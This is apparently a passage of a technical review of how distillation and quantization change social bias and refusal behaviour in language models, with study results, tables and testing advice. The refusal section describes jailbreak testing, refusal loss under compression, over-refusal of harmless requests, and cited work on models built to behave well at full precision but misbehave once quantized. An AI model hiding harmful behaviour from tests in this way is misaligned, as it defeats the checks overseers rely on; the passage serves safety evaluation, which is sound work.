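*Fair Distillation* (Delobelle and Berendt, 2022) edited the teacher's predictions before the student learned from them. Whenever the teacher predicted a missing word, the method replaced the probabilities of "he" and "she" with their average. In the earlier surgeon example, the same rule would give "his" and "her" about 50% each. The student could then no longer learn the assumption about gender from the teacher's probabilities, but it also trained on ordinary text, where the assumption remained.

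In English, distillation itself produced most of the improvement in how strongly mentioning a well-paid job shifts a model towards "he" or "she". On this measure, where 0 is ideal, BERT scored 1.16, the ordinary DistilBERT −0.27 and the FairDistillation student −0.16. In Dutch, the student scored 1.14, about the same as its teacher, but its general preference for "he" fell by almost half, and the number of professions for which it ranked "she" first rose from 1 to 15.

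Accuracy fell slightly in Dutch and more in English. In English, accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell to 85.5%, compared with 92.8% for DistilBERT, although a smaller training set may explain part of this. The score on a test of whether sentences are grammatical fell from 51.3 to 38.5. The rule may have contributed, because it evens out "he" and "she" regardless of whether the sentence makes clear which is right, as in one about somebody's sister. It also works only for words that the model stores as a single token. Many names that signal a person's ethnicity are split into several tokens, so the method can't yet handle them.

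## What quantization does to bias

Quantization shifts every parameter slightly, and methods such as GPTQ choose the shifts without regard to gender, religion or race. The shifts can still change how a model treats people, because many of its answers depend on small differences between probabilities.

### How rounding changes an answer

To answer the question about who is bad at maths, the model scores each possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. The gap between the top two scores is the margin. Rounding the weights changes both scores a little, and if the second score overtakes the first, the answer changes.

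Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, put this into a formula. They treat the change in the margin as random noise that follows a bell curve centred on zero. If *m* is the margin before quantization and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, the chance that the answer flips is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An answer with a margin of *m* = 0.5*σ* flips about 31% of the time, and one with a margin of *m* = 2*σ* flips about 2% of the time.

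Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on reward models, which score other models' answers, for example during alignment training. They did not test it on stereotypes. Quantizing eight reward models to 4 bits changed 1.1% to 12.3% of their choices between two answers. In one model, 119 of 2,985 choices changed, but accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, because 60 right choices became wrong and 59 wrong ones became right.

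The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and method. For chat models used as judges, it predicted too few in two of six cases. In the worst case, it predicted that 24% of choices would flip, and 38% did. The margin is therefore more useful for identifying which answers are at risk than for predicting how many will change.

With plain rounding, each bit removed doubles the spacing between available values, which roughly doubles the noise. The table shows a hypothetical answer whose margin is eight times the noise at 8 bits.

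| Bits per parameter | Margin in noise units | Chance of a flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | Practically zero |
| 6 | 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 40% |

The same answer can be safe at 8 bits and close to a coin toss at 3.

Rounding errors can raise the average level of bias even if they don't favor biased answers. Suppose 100 of a model's answers have narrow margins, 80 of them unbiased and 20 biased, and rounding flips a tenth of each group. Eight answers become biased and two become unbiased, so the model has six more biased answers. If the 100 answers had been split evenly, five would have flipped each way and the average would not have changed. Shewale and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their reward models. A wrong choice with a narrow margin was 1.5 to 3 times as likely to flip as a right one, but right choices were so much more common that quantization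 usually did more harm than good.

### Effective bits per weight

Since the noise depends on the number of bits, a comparison of two models has to start from each model's effective bits per weight. This is the total size of the stored weights, in bits, divided by the number of weights. Most of the files that Ferrara measured held 11% to 40% more bits than their labels implied.

Two models labeled "2-bit" can differ in their average bits per weight because quantization software gives some parts of a model more bits than others. In the "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B, the largest blocks use 2.14 bits per weight, the attention weights 3.55 and the output layer 4.53, for an overall average of 2.789. The "2-bit" version of Google's Gemma-4-31B averages 2.220, so the Qwen version uses about a quarter more bits per weight.

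A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights also adds 0.25 bits per weight, which turns 3 bits into 3.25. This effective figure covers only the stored weights. Different software can run the same file with arithmetic at different precisions, and rounding the activations adds further noise.

### Losing the answer "unknown"

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal tested three chat models at five levels of precision, from 16 bits down to 3. They reused the 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions from their pruning experiment. The right answer to each question is some form of "unknown". Each of the 15 versions answered every question five times, for a total of 911,100 responses.

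They then picked the questions on which the 16-bit model had never given a stereotyped answer, and counted how many got at least one stereotyped answer after quantization. The last two columns show how much perplexity rose.

| Model | Newly biased, 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Perplexity rise, 4-bit | Perplexity rise, 3-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
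| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

In the pruning experiment, models that guessed afresh at each attempt could have inflated a similar count. That is less of a problem here, because answers that became stereotyped mostly stayed that way across attempts. The 3-bit Phi gave stereotyped answers 19.5% of the time across all the previously unbiased questions, which means it did so in about nine out of ten attempts at the 21.1% of questions that changed. The figures for Mistral and Qwen are similar.

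The meaning of the flipped answers is less clear. Rath and Maliakkal argue that a heavily quantized model loses the ability to withhold judgment and falls back on stereotypes from its main training phase. The first claim is well supported. On average, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

But these figures also imply that answers against the stereotype roughly doubled, from 6.1% to 12.7%. The lost "unknown" answers were split almost evenly between the two people in the question. The BBQ bias score, which subtracts the share of answers against the stereotype from the share that match it, would have gone from 11.4% to 11.5%. The 3-bit models chose a person without evidence far more often, but their average lean towards stereotypes barely changed. Individual models may have differed from this average. Mistral, for instance, gave stereotyped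 answers more than a third of the time at 3 bits, which is more than random guessing would produce.

Rath and Maliakkal also claim that perplexity doesn't reveal the change. In their abstract, they report that perplexity rises by under 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but their table shows this only for Mistral. Phi's perplexity rose by 10.5% at 4 bits and 83.3% at 3, which any developer would notice. They describe Mistral's result at 3 bits as a 173-fold disparity, although 17.7 is only 1.7 times 10.2 and the two percentages measure different things. Their results do support the weaker claim that a developer can't use perplexity to tell which of two models has picked up more new bias. At 3 bits, Qwen's perplexity rose much more than Mistral's, yet only 6.0% of Qwen's previously unbiased questions became biased, compared with 17.7% of Mistral's.

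### Flips that cancel out

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) looked for such changes in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* by comparing each quantized model's answers with the original's, question by question. They tested five quantized versions of each of ten chat models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One version used plain rounding at 8 bits, and the other four used plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant at 4 bits. Every model answered nearly 86,000 questions from 13 datasets. Two datasets concern income and credit, and the others test for stereotypes, toxic text and the ability to recognize bias.

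Bias flipping is a change from a biased answer to an unbiased one, or the reverse. In one example, researchers prompted Qwen2.5-14B to answer as a Malaysian and explain why older adults should have little say in policy. The original model disagreed with the premise and praised older people's experience. A 4-bit version listed reasons to limit their say, such as poor health and weak digital skills, before adding that these were generalizations.

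After correcting for the large number of tests, Hua and colleagues found a significant change in 11.4% of the average bias scores, with rises about as common as falls. Even where the average did not change, 13% to 14% of individual answers flipped on BBQ and on a word-matching test, and 21% flipped on FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations.

The 21% depends on Llama Guard, a program that classified each piece of free text as safe or unsafe. A graduate student checked it by hand on three other datasets. When the program reported a change between two answers, it was right 64% of the time, and when it reported no change, 88% of the time. Because it reports some changes that didn't happen and misses some that did, the true rate could be higher or lower. The figures for BBQ and word matching don't have this problem, because the answers come from a fixed list.

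These results fit the margin account. Answers that the model clearly preferred rarely changed. When it spread its probability widely over the options, 10% to 20% of answers flipped on most datasets. Hua and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty causes flips. They trained one copy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to be more certain of its answers to BBQ questions and another to be less certain, then quantized both to 4 bits. The less certain the model was, the more answers flipped. Such training may change other things about a model, but this is the most direct evidence that narrow margins matter for social bias as well as in reward models.

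The number of bits mattered more than the method. Quantization to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the average scores. At 4 bits, the share was 9% for GPTQ, 11% for AWQ, 12% for plain rounding and 13% for SmoothQuant.

Larger models were not consistently more stable, although in the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, the share of choices within two noise units of a flip fell from 25% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7% at 8 billion. One possible reason for the difference is that larger reward models are better at distinguishing the better of two answers, whereas an ambiguous question about two strangers contains no extra information for a larger model to use.

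### Groups that move in opposite directions

Flips can also shift bias from one group to another. Hua and colleagues measured the net change in bias on BBQ by subtracting the share of answers that became unbiased from the share that became biased. Across all the quantized models, net bias rose by 1.6 percentage points for questions about men and fell by 1.1 points for questions about short people. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B alone, it rose by 7 points for men and fell by 10.3 points for short people.

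The most extreme figures should be read with caution. Hua and colleagues write that the effects on different groups varied by up to 33 points within the same model, but the two ends of that range come from different models. The fall of 14.1 points for short people was in a version of Qwen2.5-14B, and the rise of 18.6 points for men was in a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Some groups also have very few questions, with 64 about short people and 40 about Nigerians, compared with 732 about men. With dozens of groups and 50 models, a few large swings would appear by chance.

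Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, looked only at gender, race and religion and found much more uniform effects. Quantization rarely changed which of the three showed the most bias. On WinoBias, the test with swapped pronouns, it usually changed the difference in accuracy between men and women by less than 3 points. On BBQ, however, bias about religion rose significantly, and bias about gender also rose significantly in the two ordinary chat models.

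The two sets of results are compatible. Broad categories average over many questions, so opposite changes in small groups cancel out. Results for small groups show those changes but also vary more by chance. Quantization probably did change Qwen2.5-14B's bias about short people, since the result held over several quantized versions, but the measured size of the change is unreliable.

### When the tests disagree about the same model

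Marcuzzi and colleagues ran the widest range of tests, using 13 benchmarks on four models, each in seven quantized versions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, and a version of each trained to reason using answers from DeepSeek's R1. The quantized versions used GPTQ at 4 and 8 bits, AWQ at 3, 4 and 8 bits, and SmoothQuant with 4- or 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

They conclude that quantization slightly increases stereotyping and reduces toxicity. The table shows some of their results for the two ordinary chat models. On RedditBias, which compares the probabilities of paired sentences, 50% is ideal. The toxicity column gives the share of continuations that a classifier marked as toxic.

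| Version | BBQ bias score | RedditBias | Toxic text | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full precision | 3.8% | 73.4% | 88.9% | 63.1% |
| AWQ, 8-bit | 5.7% | 73.3% | 88.2% | 62.0% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.0% | 72.9% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 13.0% | 66.7% | 52.4% | 42.6% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights | 2.3% | 65.7% | 24.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full precision | 2.2% | 74.8% | 56.5% | 79.7% |
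| AWQ, 3-bit | 2.2% | 73.3% | 19.4% | 74.6% |

The 3-bit Llama is more than three times as biased as the original on BBQ, but less biased on RedditBias. Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute the fall on RedditBias to greater uncertainty, with the quantized model giving both sentences in a pair a lower probability and showing a weaker preference between them.

Random noise could also explain the size of the drop. The original Llama preferred the stereotyped sentence in 73.4% of pairs. If rounding flipped 14% of its preferences at random, in both directions, the score would fall to about 66.7%, which matches the result. Most answers on this test start out biased, so random flips lower the score. On BBQ, a model with alignment training usually gives the right answer, "unknown", so random flips add biased answers. The same noise can therefore make a model look better on one test and worse on another.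 It may also have contributed to the lower bias of the early 8-bit models on tests with paired sentences.

Guessing would bring the BBQ score close to zero, so it can't explain all of the rise. The 3-bit Llama scored 13%, so when it stopped answering "unknown" it chose the stereotype more often than the alternative. This result is better evidence of stereotyping than the averages of Rath and Maliakkal, in which both kinds of wrong answer grew by the same amount.

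The SmoothQuant version of Llama had the lowest bias score of any version, but its general knowledge score had fallen by more than 15 points. Its fairness on BBQ may be partly the "vacuous neutrality" of a damaged model.

Marcuzzi and colleagues explicitly told the models to continue sentences from Wikipedia in a toxic way, or to write toxic text in the role of a member of some group. The fall in toxicity means that quantized models did this less often, but it doesn't show that they became more polite in ordinary use. To avoid counting gibberish as good behaviour, the researchers had a larger Llama model remove continuations that didn't follow the prompt. They also found that shorter answers were not the main cause of the fall. Still, a model that is worse at producing toxic text on request has probably become somewhat worse at following instructions in general. Differences in toxicity between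 groups hardly changed.

Stereotyping rose mainly in the Llama model. Six of its seven quantized versions had significantly higher BBQ bias scores than the original, while Qwen2.5-14B barely changed even at 3 bits. All the results come from a single run, so small differences between versions may not appear again if the tests are repeated.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

People seldom give a chatbot three options to choose from, so Ferrara tested whether quantization changes bias in free text when multiple-choice results stay the same. He mainly tested Qwen3.6-27B, at full precision and in versions compressed to as little as about one bit per weight, and used Gemma-4-31B as a check.

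Quantization had no visible effect on Qwen's answers to multiple-choice questions. Qwen answered "unknown" to 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions at both 16 bits and 1.1 bits. Its StereoSet score stayed between 58% and 60%, and it kept refusing openly harmful requests. But if Qwen's training data included BBQ questions, it may give the expected answer in that format regardless of what it would write elsewhere.

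To test free text, Ferrara used 320 requests in eight languages that allow a stereotyped answer but don't require one. In one request, a user writing a university brochure in German asks which nationalities would suit especially hard-working characters. The 4-bit version replied that no serious evidence links diligence to nationality, while the 1-bit version wrote a line about Korean discipline.

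Two models judged the answers. Qwen3-8B is a small relative of the model under test, and Claude Sonnet-5, from Anthropic, is unrelated to it.

| Effective bits per weight | Stereotyped, according to Qwen3-8B | Stereotyped, according to Claude Sonnet-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5.235 | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 2.789 | 5.3% | 26.7% |
| 1.128 | 7.8% | 26.6% |

The independent judge found a stereotype in about a quarter of the answers from a model that passed the multiple-choice tests almost perfectly. The rise with compression is much less certain, because it is clear only in Qwen3-8B's scores, while Claude's are roughly flat. There is good reason to trust the flat result more, since Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85% of the time on a smaller set of answers, while Qwen3-8B's verdicts did not correlate with either model's.

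The 16-bit model may have produced just as many stereotypes, but neither judge scored it, so these results can't show whether quantization caused any of them. Ferrara's summary overstates this evidence by calling increased bias the "principal side effect" of quantization, although the paper itself describes the rise as provisional.

A second test, which asks the model to continue an already biased text, gives better support for a rise in bias. Claude judged 13.5% of the continuations biased in the 4-bit version, 23.0% in the 2-bit version and 37.6% in the one-bit version. Qwen3-8B's judgments also showed a rise. The one-bit version comes from a separate process, so the fairest comparison is between the 4-bit and 2-bit versions, where the difference is too large to put down to chance. Because the text pushes the model towards bias, the test may measure how well the model resists a bad prompt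 more than what it would write unprompted. The test has no 16-bit result either.

Ferrara also selected 48 requests to which the 4-bit model gave six neutral answers and the one-bit model gave at least one stereotyped answer. This selection can't show a net change, because it leaves out requests where the stereotype disappeared. An independent judge found no biased content in 10 of the 48, and some of the 33 it rated as clear stereotypes are doubtful. One of these was a speech praising colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador for their dedication, which the user had asked for.

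Ferrara explains the gap between the two kinds of test with the same formula as Shewale and colleagues. Alignment training directly rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and choosing the unbiased option, which should give those answers wide margins. It trains the model less directly to leave stereotypes out of long answers, so the margins there may be narrow. Quantization methods don't specifically protect the weights involved, because their calibration text is mostly code and ordinary chat. The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the margins, and three points on a curve can't confirm it.

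Switching on reasoning roughly halved Qwen's rate of stereotyped answers and made no difference to Gemma's. Both results rest on the less reliable judge.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Studies disagree partly because they quantize models to different precisions, so a general claim about quantization and bias is of little use without the number of bits. Results at 8 bits are mostly reassuring, results at 4 bits are mixed, and the most alarming figures come from 3 bits or fewer. In Rath and Maliakkal's experiment, going from 4 to 3 bits roughly tripled the number of newly biased questions for Mistral and Qwen and increased it sixfold for Phi.

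Qwen models changed less than others in several of these experiments. Qwen2.5-7B had the fewest newly biased questions, Qwen2.5-14B kept its BBQ score when quantized to 3 bits, and Qwen2-7B was among the most stable models that Hua and colleagues tested. Qwen models may have wider margins on such questions, or may have seen more of them in training.

Better quantization methods don't reliably prevent flips. GPTQ preserved the layer outputs of one of the reward models about three times as accurately as plain rounding, yet it changed 9.2% of the model's choices, while plain rounding changed 7.0%. Shewale and colleagues point out that GPTQ minimizes the average error, which doesn't depend on how close each choice is to flipping. The best method also varies by model. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered toxicity more than GPTQ did in Llama but less in Qwen2.5-14B.

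Even the same questions can measure different things. Rath and Maliakkal asked for a single letter and counted how often it stood for "unknown". Marcuzzi and colleagues let the model reason step by step before it chose. Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full text of each option, without having the model write an answer. By that method, "unknown" got a probability close to zero and the models were typically split about evenly between the two people, so most of the flips on BBQ must have been from one person to the other. This test can't detect the loss of caution that Rath and Maliakkal found, because the models showed almost no caution to begin with.

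### Old bias, new bias and redistribution

A stereotyped answer from a quantized model may be one that the original would also have given. By a rough estimate from the experiment with five levels of precision, a little under half of the stereotyped answers at 3 bits came on questions where the 16-bit model had never given one. The rest came on questions where it already had. On questions that had nearly always drawn a stereotype at full precision, the 3-bit models still gave it 71% of the time, down from 96%. Quantization thus removed some old bias and added new bias. The total rose because the models had started with many more unbiased answers than stereotyped ones, so more answers could become stereotyped than could stop being so.

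At 4 bits, by contrast, only 2% to 6% of the unbiased questions changed, so most of the bias in an ordinary 4-bit model is probably inherited. A company that finds stereotypes in such a model can't assume that a full-precision version would be free of them.

Redistribution can leave total bias unchanged, so it needs a separate check. It also affects comparisons between models. In the ranking of the ten models from least to most biased on FMT10K, plain rounding to 4 bits moved Qwen2.5-3B from fifth to first and Llama-3.2-1B from second to fourth. A developer who picks the least biased model at full precision and then quantizes it may end up with a more biased model than if they had compared the models after quantization.

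## Whether compression weakens refusals, and how to test and repair it

Before a model is compressed, its developers usually test whether it refuses harmful requests. But the copy on a user's laptop is often a 4-bit version that a third party made with a single command. Kaya (2026) observes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people usually check only whether such a copy is still capable, and assume it still refuses harmful requests.

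### Versions that write well but refuse less

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, ran the same tests of writing quality and refusals on 51 combinations of model and format. The six models came from four families, and the largest had about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 points of the original's, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A developer who checked only quality would probably approve such a version.

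Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points. Refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points across the ten. The largest drops were in two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rates fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while their quality scores rose by more than 8 points.

The table groups the compressed versions by format. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models on their own computers. The last column gives the largest change in refusals, in either direction, based on a language model's judgments of the answers.

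| Format | Versions | Hidden dangers | Rejected after safety tests | Largest change in refusals (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1, plus the near miss | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

The 4-bit GGUF versions hardly changed, while nine of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions failed at the same nominal precision. Rounding may not be the only cause of this difference. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in different software from the others, and a quality gain of 8 points is more than rounding would normally produce. If the software presented the requests to the model differently, that could have affected both scores.

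A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and all ten cases remained, so the largest losses are unlikely to be one judge's mistake. The smaller losses are less certain. The 3-bit case, for example, counts as a hidden danger because its refusals fell by 13.6 points on the study's direct measure, but the first judge found no change above 8.2 points in any 3-bit version.

Kadadekar also looked for a quality measure that could replace a safety test. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. A developer who relied on a pattern found in one model could therefore misjudge the safety of another.

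### Why other tests found smaller losses

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Ferrara compressed to about one bit per weight, kept refusing about 98% of openly harmful requests at every compressed size. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) assessed 66 quantized variants of four models and found that safety could fall whether quantization came during or after training. No method was consistently the safest. At 4 bits, the QUIK method did best with a Llama model but worst with a Mistral model, for which AWQ did best. But in Kadadekar's tests, a Mistral model lost 16 points with AWQ.

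Results differ widely even for the same small model. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters in the 4-bit NF4 format. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table compares their results with Kadadekar's. Kaya measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, so a fall in that rate appears in the table as a move towards refusal.

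| Model | 4-bit method | Study | Change towards refusal (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | Kadadekar | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | Kadadekar | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | Kaya | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | −20.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | Kaya | +5.2 |

Small size can't be the whole explanation, because small models kept their refusals in some of these tests and large models can lose theirs. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the effects of compressing only the KV cache, the store of intermediate results, and not the weights. Qwen-2.5-72B refused 98.8% of harmful requests with an uncompressed cache, 98.1% with a 3-bit cache and 1.5% with a 2-bit one. Among the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B also kept their refusals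 at 3 bits, but DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell from 93.8% to 47.7%.

The compression method matters, but its name alone is a poor guide to its effect on refusals. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ versions came from different software than Kadadekar's, so they may contain different rounding errors.

The requests differ too. Ferrara's figure covers openly harmful requests, which a model with alignment training probably refuses by a wide margin. Kaya used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. The full-precision Llama already complied with 45% of them, so its margins were probably narrower.

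None of these studies tested models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with the same AWQ and GPTQ software and the same requests. Ferrara's compressed versions of the 27B model don't include AWQ or GPTQ, so it remains untested whether the model's size or its compression format protected its refusals.

### One build's rounding error

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights has the same effect, or whether the particular errors matter. The default 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, 10.3 points fewer than the original. Kaya then made six versions with errors of the same size in a different pattern, three by shuffling the real errors within small groups of weights and three by using random noise. Compliance in these versions fell by only 1.1 points on average. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real error, compliance rose by 3.7 points, though this could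 be chance. With half the real error, compliance fell by 5.8 points, while the model's likelihood score, which is closely related to perplexity, barely changed.

Compression had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B. When Kaya forced each reply to begin with a few words of agreement, the 4-bit version produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Shuffled and random errors again had almost no average effect. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

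Shewale and colleagues' margin formula treats rounding as noise that is equally likely to push an answer either way. Kaya's experiment suggests that the errors in one build can push many answers in the same direction. That would explain why two 4-bit copies of the same model behave differently, and why neither the number of bits nor perplexity predicts which copy has changed. But six random versions are a small sample, and the three shuffled ones lowered Llama's compliance by an average of 4.8 points, almost half the real effect.

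### Who is affected

An accidental loss of refusals makes little difference to a determined misuser, who can remove them on purpose, but it matters more to people who rely on them. A small firm might use a compressed model for the chat window on its website. Visitors can't alter the weights, so the model's refusals are an obstacle to anyone trying to abuse the service, and the firm may not know that they have weakened. A family or school that runs a local model has the same problem, and usually has nobody who can test the model.

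These users also suffer when a model refuses too much. Kaya's 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the average refusal rate for safe requests rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but the rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B rose by 22.4 points and the rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 15.2.

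Someone can also deliberately build a model that becomes dangerous when compressed. Kaya and Kadadekar both cite work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized, so tests of the original model would not catch the problem.

### Testing the version that people will run

A useful test runs the exact file that users will get, in the software and with the settings they will use. Abbas and colleagues found that even how requests are grouped for processing can change whether a model refuses. They ran an 8-bit version of SmolLM2-1.7B twice on the same 520 harmful requests, changing only the order, and therefore which requests the computer processed together. Only 4% of the answers were identical in both runs, and 35 switched between refusal and compliance, compared with one at full precision. The 4-bit NF4 format did not have this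 weakness in their multiple-choice tests. The settings to match also include the precision of the KV cache, because lowering it can remove refusals without changing the model file.

The requests should include openly harmful ones, jailbreaks, and harmless ones that sound alarming. Multiple-choice safety questions are a poor substitute. Kharinaev and colleagues gave such questions to a Llama model and to a copy modified not to refuse, and the test did not distinguish between them.

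Ferrara found that refusals reveal little about bias, so the test also needs open-ended questions. Testers should report the results separately by group and by language. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and found that its share of safe answers to harmful requests fell by 4.6 percentage points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. They counted nonsense separately from safe answers, so some of the decline may have occurred because the model became worse at those languages.

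The most informative comparison is paired, with the original and the compressed model answering the same requests. If *b* requests get a refusal only from the compressed model, *c* get one only from the original, and *n* is the total, then

$$\text{change in refusal rate} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

In Kaya's jailbreak test, 67 of 400 outcomes changed. The compressed Llama stopped complying in 54 cases and started complying in 13, which gives the 10.3-point drop in compliance. If rounding were equally likely to cause either change, the 67 cases should have split about evenly.

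Some answers will change even when nothing important has. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of requests in the forced-reply test without significantly changing the overall rate, and Kaya recommends including an 8-bit version to check for noise. Using more requests reduces the effect of this noise on the overall rate. If 10% of answers change at random, the rate can easily shift by 6 points in either direction in a test with 100 requests, but will usually stay within 3 points in a test with 500.

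Automated counts can miss many refusals. Abbas and colleagues began with a common type of program, which searches the start of each answer for phrases such as "I can't". It missed refusals in which one family of models wrote the apostrophe as a curly character, and others that came after a long introduction. In a sample that was labelled by two people and deliberately included many of these difficult cases, the program found only a third of the refusals. A corrected version found 80%, and WildGuard, a language model trained for this task, found 95%.

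An error that is the same before and after compression can make a real change look smaller but can't create a false one. An error that compression alters can, for example when a quantized model words its refusals differently. The corrected program recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. After adjusting for the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful answers rose by 2.6. These estimates assume that the program made similar errors at both precisions, which the sample was too small to confirm.

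Kadadekar's records suggest that such testing takes little computing time. Generating and judging the safety answers for all 51 versions took about 50 hours on single graphics processors, or roughly an hour per version. Kadadekar also proposes a shortcut based on how a model words its refusals, because versions that had lost many refusals also began their remaining ones in more varied ways. The shortcut flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous versions and classed 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. But Kadadekar set its threshold using the same data, and checking the change in refusal rate alone caught eight of the ten.

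### Repairing a quantized model

The simplest remedy is to use more bits where memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. If a device has room for only 4 bits, another 4-bit build may help. Kaya's GGUF version, Q4_K_M, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5-3B, but Kaya found no way to predict this without testing.

The calibration text for GPTQ and AWQ may contain few requests that a model should refuse. Alignment-aware quantization therefore adds a measure of safe behaviour to the usual goal, so a rounding choice that weakens refusals counts as an error even if it doesn't affect ordinary text. Kadadekar cites two recent methods of this kind but did not test them, and recommends testing any such method's safety directly.

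Al Hakim and colleagues instead protect individual weights. For each weight *w*, they calculate how sensitive the model's behaviour is to a small change, using the average squared gradient on 128 examples. They do this for stereotypes, for responses to harmful requests and for general text. The fairness score is

$$\text{score}_{\text{fair}}(w) = I_{\text{fair}}(w) - \beta\, I_{\text{general}}(w)$$

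where *I* is the sensitivity and *β* sets how much general ability counts against a weight. They calculate a safety score in the same way and add the two. The highest-ranked weights stay at 16 bits and the rest go to 4.

They tried this with AWQ on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gains, answered safely.

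| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |

The protected version did far better than the original, which is hard to explain because the method only preserves original weights. It may have become more cautious in general, but Al Hakim and colleagues did not report refusals of harmless requests. The other two models gained much less, between 4 and 9 points over the original in Korean and Arabic. Fairness improved only slightly. On a 0-to-1 measure of how evenly it recognizes toxic comments about different groups, Llama scored 0.739 at full precision, 0.732 with ordinary AWQ and 0.743 with the protected version.

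The method also gives up much of the memory saving. The main test kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, for an average of 11.2 bits (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4). At that average, an 8-billion-parameter model would take 11.2 GB, compared with 4 GB at 4 bits and 8 GB at 8 bits. In the same experiments, the plain 8-bit version mostly stayed close to the original. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits would reduce the size to 6.4 GB. At that level, Llama gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time on one English test, compared with 6.1% for the original, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

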